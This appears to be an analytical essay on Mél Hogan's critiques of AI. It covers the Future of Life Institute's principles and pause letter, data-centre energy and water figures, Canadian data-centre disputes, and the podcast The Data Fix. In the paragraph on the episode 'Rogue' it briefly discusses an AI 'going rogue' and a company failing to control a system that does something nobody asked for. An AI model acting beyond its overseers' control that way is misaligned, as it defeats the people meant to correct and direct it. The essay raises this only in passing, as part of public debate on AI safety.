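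It is disputed whether the Future of Life Institute is longtermist. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the institute says it is not a longtermist or effective altruist organization. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. The institute had close ties to both longtermism and effective altruism in 2017, when the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill attended the conference and the Open Philanthropy Project helped pay for it. However, Blue and Hogan's brief account of these ideas is questionable. They credit effective altruism to Bostrom, but MacAskill and Toby Ord did far more to found the movement. They also define it as a belief in creating wealth for the public good, but earning money to give away is only one of its strategies.

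A larger difficulty is that a person can fear an AI catastrophe without being a longtermist. Blue and Hogan write of "existential risks for yet-to-be born humans", but leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years, according to the institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). If those experts are right, most of the people in danger are already alive, and ordinary concern for them is reason enough to act.

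Still, the institute cared most about the long-term principles. Max Tegmark, its president, wrote in the annual report that the principles "had real teeth" because they mention self-improving AI, superintelligence and existential risk. He did not list privacy or shared prosperity. Dan Weld, a University of Washington computer scientist who signed the principles, complained at the time that the one against assuming limits on AI's future abilities was "a distraction" from nearer problems such as job losses.

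*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. All of them then rated AI's possible effects. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, these headlines reduced the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment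 did not reproduce it.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed stock of worry that doomsday stories use up, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. Blue and Hogan are also concerned with what lawmakers and funders attend to over several years, which a few headlines in an online survey can't measure. News coverage may be different too, since McKelvey and colleagues say that the pause letter framed months of reporting on AI. Such attention doesn't seem to last, though. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that campaigns about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

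Some later critics share the complaint about priorities but take the long-term risks seriously. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that extreme positions on superintelligence get in the way of governing AI well. This is easier to defend than Blue and Hogan's version, which also accuses longtermists of drawing on racist, sexist and eugenic ideas. Blue and Hogan cite one article for the link to eugenics and say in a footnote that the details are beyond their scope. The institute's pause letter cites eugenics as an example of a dangerous technology that society has halted.

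### Did the letter oversell AI?

Soon after the pause letter appeared, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. The institute had cited a paper by the four as evidence that AI is dangerous. Blue and Hogan agree with the four that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" exaggerate what the software can do, and that treating software as an agent shifts responsibility away from the companies that sell it.

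In early 2023 the objection had some force. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes on tasks that mostly involve software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. That is roughly 400 times GPT-4's time horizon, although the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact. METR had to change them because the tasks behind its original measure mostly took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) noted.

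The institute was early in calling AI "human-competitive" but right about the direction, and the charge of overselling has become less convincing. The point about responsibility still holds, because a company is at least as responsible for a product that works as for one that doesn't.

### Who was in the room

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, an undated profile on its website, calls the institute's conferences "invite-only". Outsiders could watch most of the talks afterwards and sign the finished principles, but they had no part in drafting them. Even fewer people helped draft the pause letter. Institute staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

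Blue and Hogan name six critics of the industry as "conspicuously absent" from the conference and from both lists of signatories. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, is in the conference's group photograph, but the other five are missing from the published list of attendees. Kate Crawford, whose book Blue and Hogan cite on environmental harm, spoke on the panel on AI and law, and the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker on the policy panel. The attendees were therefore less uniform than Blue and Hogan suggest, though people from AI companies and university computer science departments far outnumbered critics of the industry.

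The institute has since given the public a larger role, at least in its public statements. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), it released a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hardin's press release cites a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement.

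Requiring public consent goes well beyond the 2017 principles, and Blue and Hogan's description of the public as a passive recipient no longer fits the institute's position. But the statement leaves open how to establish that the public had agreed. The public would also be answering a question the institute chose, about superintelligence, with no say over whether it should come before wages, policing or electricity.

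Blue and Hogan's argument about agenda-setting holds despite the errors in their article. In 2017 the institute picked the topic, wrote the first draft and chose the people who would vote on it. Six years later, its pause letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles as support for its demands. The California Legislature also took up the principles in *California ACR 96* (2023), a resolution that recites them and describes them as the result of a collaboration among researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists and philosophers. Good intentions and sensible principles would not change the fact that a private organization was setting the agenda.

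### Whether the process serves the industry

Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference. Blue and Hogan argue that the 2017 one was the work of wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI, and they apply Berg's warning about corporate scientists to it. Their argument is persuasive for the principles. Elon Musk sponsored the conference and spoke at it, and at least fifteen speakers came from technology companies, including Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Apple and Baidu. Each principle needed 90% support, so fifteen of the 146 participants could block one. There is no evidence that company guests voted as a bloc, but such a rule favours statements that no company would object to, and the principles that passed are voluntary and carry no penalties.

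The pause letter is harder to fit into the argument. It asked the leading companies to stop their most valuable work and to accept liability and new regulators. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes none of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and none of the three companies paused. Blue and Hogan say that a pause is "significantly at odds with the profit-seeking motives of the tech industry", which is hard to reconcile with treating the call for one as a way of entrenching the industry's control.

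Some companies could have gained from a pause. Stopping at the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while others worked to catch up, and the signatories included Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. It also thought that the companies would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, in which case a pause for everyone would have suited them. Talk of dangerously powerful AI may also be good advertising. But a company would have to value these possible side benefits very highly to want the whole letter enacted.

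The Future of Life Institute now says that it accepts no donations from AI companies and is funded by an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave in 2021. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), published seven months before Blue and Hogan's article, the institute opposes AI that concentrates power and calls the development of the most advanced systems "unsafe and unaccountable". But Blue and Hogan are right about one passage of the pause letter, which says that decisions about AI must not be left to "unelected tech leaders" and then asks those leaders' companies to help write the safety protocols while society gets "a chance to adapt".

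### What Blue and Hogan want instead

Blue and Hogan warn that public engagement can become an end in itself and a substitute for political struggle. They want debate about what AI is for, stronger powers for regulators to halt harmful uses, a transfer of AI's profits from private interests to "public commons", and wider changes to existing hierarchies of power.

They object that principle 14, on benefiting as many people as possible, does not explain how to do so in an unequal world. Their own proposal is open to the same criticism, because it takes up only part of one paragraph and includes no law, tax or agency. They do not discuss principle 15, which says that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. Their proposal would go further than that principle because it would change who holds the profits, whereas the principle leaves sharing to the goodwill of the people who have them.

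The power to halt harmful uses is the most practical of their proposals, and it would apply to systems already on the market. The institute's pause letter called for a stop to the training of new models but explicitly allowed existing systems to stay in use. Under that pause, a company could have kept using a hiring program that discriminated against women. A regulator of the kind Blue and Hogan describe could order the company to switch it off without taking a position on superintelligence.

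## AI data centers in Canada and the podcast The Data Fix

Since about 2024, Hogan has written and spoken mostly about AI, often for people outside universities. Hogan has published a policy brief and essays, given public lectures, and appeared at events with groups that oppose data centers in their towns. The claims in this newer work are harder to check because they concern a whole industry, whereas the Utah article traced one agency's dependence on one city's water.

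### The brief on extractive AI

In their policy brief *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer describe AI as an industry that takes resources, labour and data from people and places. The publisher, McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, dates it to October 2021, but that can't be right because the brief links to news stories from as late as March 2024.

The argument starts with AI's need for more computing power than most companies can supply for themselves. They rent it from "hyperscale" data centers, the very large buildings that Amazon, Microsoft and Google use. Only a few firms can pay for such buildings, and those firms gain influence over governments and power companies. The brief's example is the revival of old coal plants. The supply chain also includes mines for cobalt, lithium and other minerals, often in conflict zones with weak labour rules. Cloud companies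 work directly with oil producers too. Google's cloud business, for instance, came to Saudi Arabia through a partnership with the oil company Aramco.

Hogan and Lepage-Richer then turn to researchers who want to make AI less wasteful, including Emma Strubell and Sasha Luccioni. These researchers have suggested that companies report their models' emissions, use smaller datasets and train models when demand for electricity is low. Hogan and Lepage-Richer reply that extraction "is not an accounting problem". In their view, efficiency measures do not address who decides that AI should grow, and they miss damage that is hard to count, such as a mine's effects on people who live nearby.

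The second point is fair, but the brief dismisses measurement too quickly. It complains that most carbon reporting rules ignore the plants that process minerals, but the rules could be changed to count those plants' emissions. Hogan's Utah case also shows why measurement matters, since outsiders couldn't judge the competing forecasts until the NSA's water records came out.

The brief also calls AI "largely the marketing tactic of the billionaire and trillionaire class". This is hard to reconcile with its claim, borrowed from Meredith Whittaker, that recent advances come from concentrated data and computing power rather than scientific breakthroughs. If more computing makes AI better, companies have a practical reason to build data centers, regardless of their marketing. The brief treats artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as a "dubious" idea that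 distracts from environmental damage. The growth METR has measured since GPT-4 makes the idea much harder to dismiss, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that it distracts people, at least for the general public.

Hogan and Lepage-Richer don't list recommendations, but they ask policymakers to treat AI as an industry that sets agendas, to weigh its benefits against its dependence on mining and fossil fuels, and to tackle the "underlying social and economic factors" behind its growth. Like Blue and Hogan's proposals on AI governance, their requests set a direction but don't propose a law or agency to pursue it. Legislators who agree would still have to turn to the efficiency researchers for measures to put in a bill.

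### Energy, electricity and water

According to the brief, hyperscale data centers use "somewhere between 1-4% of global energy supplies". The International Energy Agency's April 2025 report *Energy and AI* put the electricity use of all data centers at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use, since most cars, furnaces and factories burn fuel directly. Data centers therefore accounted for about 0.3% of final energy use. The brief's lowest figure is about three times too high, and its highest is more than ten times too high.

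If Hogan and Lepage-Richer meant electricity, the agency's estimate is near the bottom of their range. The agency expected data centers to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity, which would still be below the brief's upper figure. But the brief is right that the share is rising quickly.

Its main figure for water is the 700,000 litres (about 185,000 gallons) of fresh water that cooled the servers during the training of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The NSA's data center in Utah uses that much in about 13 hours at its recent rate.

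In 2024 Hogan published two essays, *The Fumes of AI*, in the journal *Critical AI*, and *AI is a Hot Mess*, which has a similar problem. According to a course page, *AI Is a Hot Mess II*, the second essay argues that AI is unsustainable both as a technology and as an ideology. As evidence, it compares the electricity used to train GPT-3 with a year's supply for 120 American homes. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* gives the same number for a precursor of ChatGPT, so the figure is standard. The amount is also small, and at roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours per home, it would run the NSA's 65-megawatt site for less than a day.

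Neither figure is a good measure of AI's impact in 2026. GPT-3 is old, newer models take far more computing to train, and running a popular model every day also uses electricity and water. *AI is a Hot Mess* adds that generative AI needs 14 to 50 times as much computing as the systems before it. That helps show the trend, but the total could still be small if the earlier systems used little computing. Totals for the industry, or for one town, would be better evidence of AI's impact than figures for training a single model.

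In *Watts and Bots* (2025), Harding and Moreno-Cruz estimated that AI's extra energy use would barely affect national emissions in the United States but could be large for some local areas. Masley, a blogger who often writes about misconceptions about data centers, disagrees about the local effects and, in *A history of the data center panic*, considers the panic over them "mostly unfounded".

The water figures from Bluffdale give Masley some support. Electricity is a different matter, because a very large data center adds a new load at one point on a grid that somebody has to reinforce. In the University of Ottawa's *Canada announces new framework around data centre projects*, a list of experts for journalists, power systems researcher Chen warns that building such large data centers so quickly strains the local electricity grid, water and land. Chen proposes a transparent framework that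 guarantees benefits to the community, the sort of practical measure the brief leaves out.

### From data center to data refinery

On 18 November 2026 Hogan gave the Stapleford Lecture, a free public lecture at the University of Regina in Saskatchewan. About 360 people came, according to the University of Regina's *2026 Stapleford Lecture Explores Our Growing Reliance on Data Centres* (2026). Hogan proposed that people stop saying "data centres" and "call them data refineries, instead".

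In the abstract of *Data Refineries*, Hogan (2026) compares data centres to refineries. People's personal and collective data goes in, products of value to big technology companies come out, and the companies keep the gains. Hogan presents the new name as a form of resistance. The abstract doesn't explain how the name would help, but it probably makes the buildings sound more industrial. "Centre" could also describe a library or a skating rink, whereas a refinery is heavy industry, and a town expects a say in where one goes. Regina has a large oil refinery, so the audience knew what living near one is like.

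The lecture also challenged the idea that AI is inevitable. Hogan suggested that technology leaders have begun to talk like prophets, and that calling a future inevitable is a way of telling people there is no point in questioning it. Hogan believes the public should have a say in how data centers develop.

The term "data refinery" fits some data centers better than others. It suits Facebook, which turns what people do on the site into targeted advertising. But much of an AI data center's work is running finished models to give people and businesses answers or software they asked for, so they benefit too. Hogan could reply that companies also learn from what users type, which makes serving people hard to separate from collecting their data. That is often true, but it depends on the contract, and calling every data center a refinery obscures that difference. Also, unlike crude oil, data isn't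 used up when it is refined. The person it came from still has it, and several other companies may have it too.

A further difficulty is that the name draws attention to data, while the quarrel in Saskatchewan has been mostly about consultation and environmental review. Bell, the Canadian telecommunications company, is building a very large AI data center near Regina. The New Democratic Party (NDP), the opposition in the provincial legislature, wants to know why the project had no environmental impact assessment. Six days before the lecture, Bamhour (2026), in *Saskatchewan NDP still seeking answers on Bell data centre*, reported the party's complaint that a long-awaited letter from the environment minister failed to explain this. The name may still be useful there if it leads people to expect an assessment for a data center, as most would for a new oil refinery.

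### The dispute over building in Canada

The NDP had been campaigning for two months by then. On 15 September 2026 its leader, Carla Beck, launched a petition to pause construction, arguing that the Saskatchewan Party government had not consulted residents. *AI data centre expansion faces growing opposition* (Chiong, 2026) puts the investment at $52 billion. On 18 September the party repeated its call for a province-wide moratorium on AI data centers, according to *Housser blasts government for lack of consultation on AI data centres* (Cairns, 2026).

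When Hogan's abstract went online in October, she was about to speak in Saskatchewan, where the main opposition party had already asked for a halt. That complicates the abstract's claim that politicians "across the political spectrum" are selling the public on AI's inevitability. The party wanted a pause, not a ban, and might drop the demand in government. Still, opponents in Saskatchewan had a large party on their side, which matters more to their chances than what anyone calls the building.

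On 4 June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a national AI strategy that includes plans for "large-scale AI data centres" and much more computing capacity by 2030. One aim is to keep more Canadian data inside the country, according to National Post's *The federal government is getting into AI data centres* (2026). Supporters call this data sovereignty, meaning Canadian control of Canadian data. A country that rents all its computing from foreign companies depends on them and their governments to keep its hospitals, banks and research running.

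Hogan treats the sovereignty argument as part of the sales pitch. There is good reason for suspicion, because a data center's location only partly determines who can get its data. Under the 2018 US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when the servers are abroad. A data center in Saskatchewan controlled by an American company would bring Canadians jobs and electricity costs, but little protection from a US court order. The sovereignty argument is stronger for a Canadian owner such as Bell, though weaker if the main customers are American. In the 2013 essay on Sealand, Hogan also warned that storing data at home could give the home government more power over it.

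The harder case for Hogan is at their own university. In December 2025, Queen's University and Bell agreed to work on a proposal for a supercomputing facility in Kingston. Queen's University's *Laying the groundwork for Canada's AI and data sovereignty* (2025) describes the facility as a foundation for research and industry needs. A climate scientist who runs a model on such a machine is not turning anyone's personal data into a product for Google. "Data refinery" would be a poor description of the Kingston plan, though a person could still oppose it because of its cost, its electricity use or Bell's involvement.

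Hogan also writes that Canadians are "largely opposed" to data centers, especially in their own communities. *Think twice* (2026), a guide to AI from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, says that "poll after poll" finds Canadians worried about AI's effects on jobs, democracy, the environment and more. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily oppose data centers, since someone might dislike chatbots and still want the construction jobs. Hogan's claim about national opinion needs support from a poll that asks about data centers.

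Local opposition to data centers sometimes succeeds. *Rejected Olds data centre project probes conversations about necessity of Alberta AI* (2026), an article in the University of Calgary's student newspaper, The Gauntlet, discusses a project in Olds, Alberta, that failed to get approval. It quotes a scholar, Christian, who thinks Canada will go on building data centers "because we will continue to need them". Christian also objects that companies ship obsolete computers to Africa and Asia, where they harm the people who live near the waste. So a person can think data centers are inevitable in general and still question how companies build and run them, a position that Hogan's account of the word "inevitable" doesn't allow for. The Olds rejection also shows that a data center isn't inevitable in any particular town, even if Canada is bound to build more.

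Hogan has joined in the organizing. On 12 June 2026 they spoke at a public event, *So an AI Data Centre is coming to your community?*, with Simon Enoch of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives and two members of the New Brunswick group Save Lorneville. The programme promised "concrete strategies" for communities and described governments as "captured" by technology companies.

### The Data Fix

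Hogan launched *The Data Fix* in January 2023 and released its 95th episode on 30 November 2026, averaging about two a month. Hogan calls it "a lefty pod about perpetual tech promises" on the podcast's page, *The Data Fix with Dr. Mél Hogan*. Each episode is a conversation of roughly an hour, usually with one guest, and has a one-word title such as *Mourning* or *Frenemies*. The episode notes link to the guest's work and often to extensive further reading.

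The podcast often covers data centers, but it also covers other subjects. In *Coalition*, from July 2026, Kris Akin and Matthew Shaw discuss a report on opposition to data centers that their coalition helped release. In *Frenemies*, Cecilia Rikap argues that anyone who wants to understand where technology is heading should look at the three big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Borders*, the 95th episode, the anthropologist and lawyer Petra Molnar discusses how governments use AI to track refugees and other people on the move in Greece, in Palestine and at the US-Mexico border.

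*Rogue*, from August 2026, is the recent episode closest to the argument over AI safety. Hogan and the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio ask when an AI has "gone rogue" and when its makers have supervised it badly. Hogan writes in the notes that listeners can refuse to believe the companies' "doom-hype" and "still be a bit worried". That is softer than the brief's position that talk of existential threat is mostly a distraction. The choice between a rogue AI and a careless company may also be false. People who worry about AI safety mostly expect both at once, with a company failing to control a system that does something nobody asked for.

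Hogan draws on the podcast in their other work. In March 2026 they gave a keynote on 12 problems with AI, many of which came from conversations with the podcast's guests, according to The Muse's *Beyond the hype*.

Guests who disagree with Hogan about the fundamentals are hard to find. No guest in the nine episodes from July to November 2026 is there to defend the industry or to argue that its environmental effects are smaller than people think. Luccioni, one of the researchers whose remedies the brief describes as too narrow, seems to have been an early guest, in an episode called *Greener*, but that would be a disagreement among critics of AI's energy use. Hogan does meet people from the other side elsewhere. Transition Accelerator (2025) put Hogan on a webinar panel in May 2025 with Elissa Downey of Ontario Power Generation, whose job includes assessing data centers as a source of growth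 for the utility.

The lack of opposing views on The Data Fix weakens Hogan's own arguments. An energy analyst who thought the alarm about data centers was overdone would probably have asked whether "1-4% of global energy supplies" meant electricity. Still, the podcast states its politics in its subtitle and has no duty to be balanced, and technology executives have many other places to speak at length.

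### Theses without generative AI

Hogan applies the same views to teaching. Hogan explains the rule against generative AI in theses in their Queen's University profile, writing that synthetic text "stands in contradiction to the goals of a higher education". Hogan is not currently taking new master's or doctoral students, so the rule applies mainly to committees and examinations.

In the podcast episode *Hollowed, with Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and Andrea Reyes Elizondo* (Hogan, 2026), the three guests urge universities to resist adopting AI uncritically. They fear that it will hollow out universities first and society afterwards.

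Hogan's stated reason for the policy is that generated text demonstrates no "intellectual capacity or rigour". This could be a claim about AI, which would get weaker as the systems improve, or a claim about the student, which is the better defence of the policy. A thesis is supposed to show what its author can do, and the better AI writes, the less an examiner can learn about the student from a well-written chapter. The claim about the student therefore gets stronger as AI improves, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that AI is useless.

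But it doesn't quite justify a complete ban. A student working in a second language might use AI to correct the grammar of an argument entirely their own, and an examiner could test the argument by asking the student about it. Hogan's rule excludes that student along with one who generated the whole chapter. The rule also depends on trust, since an examiner often can't tell from the text alone who wrote it.
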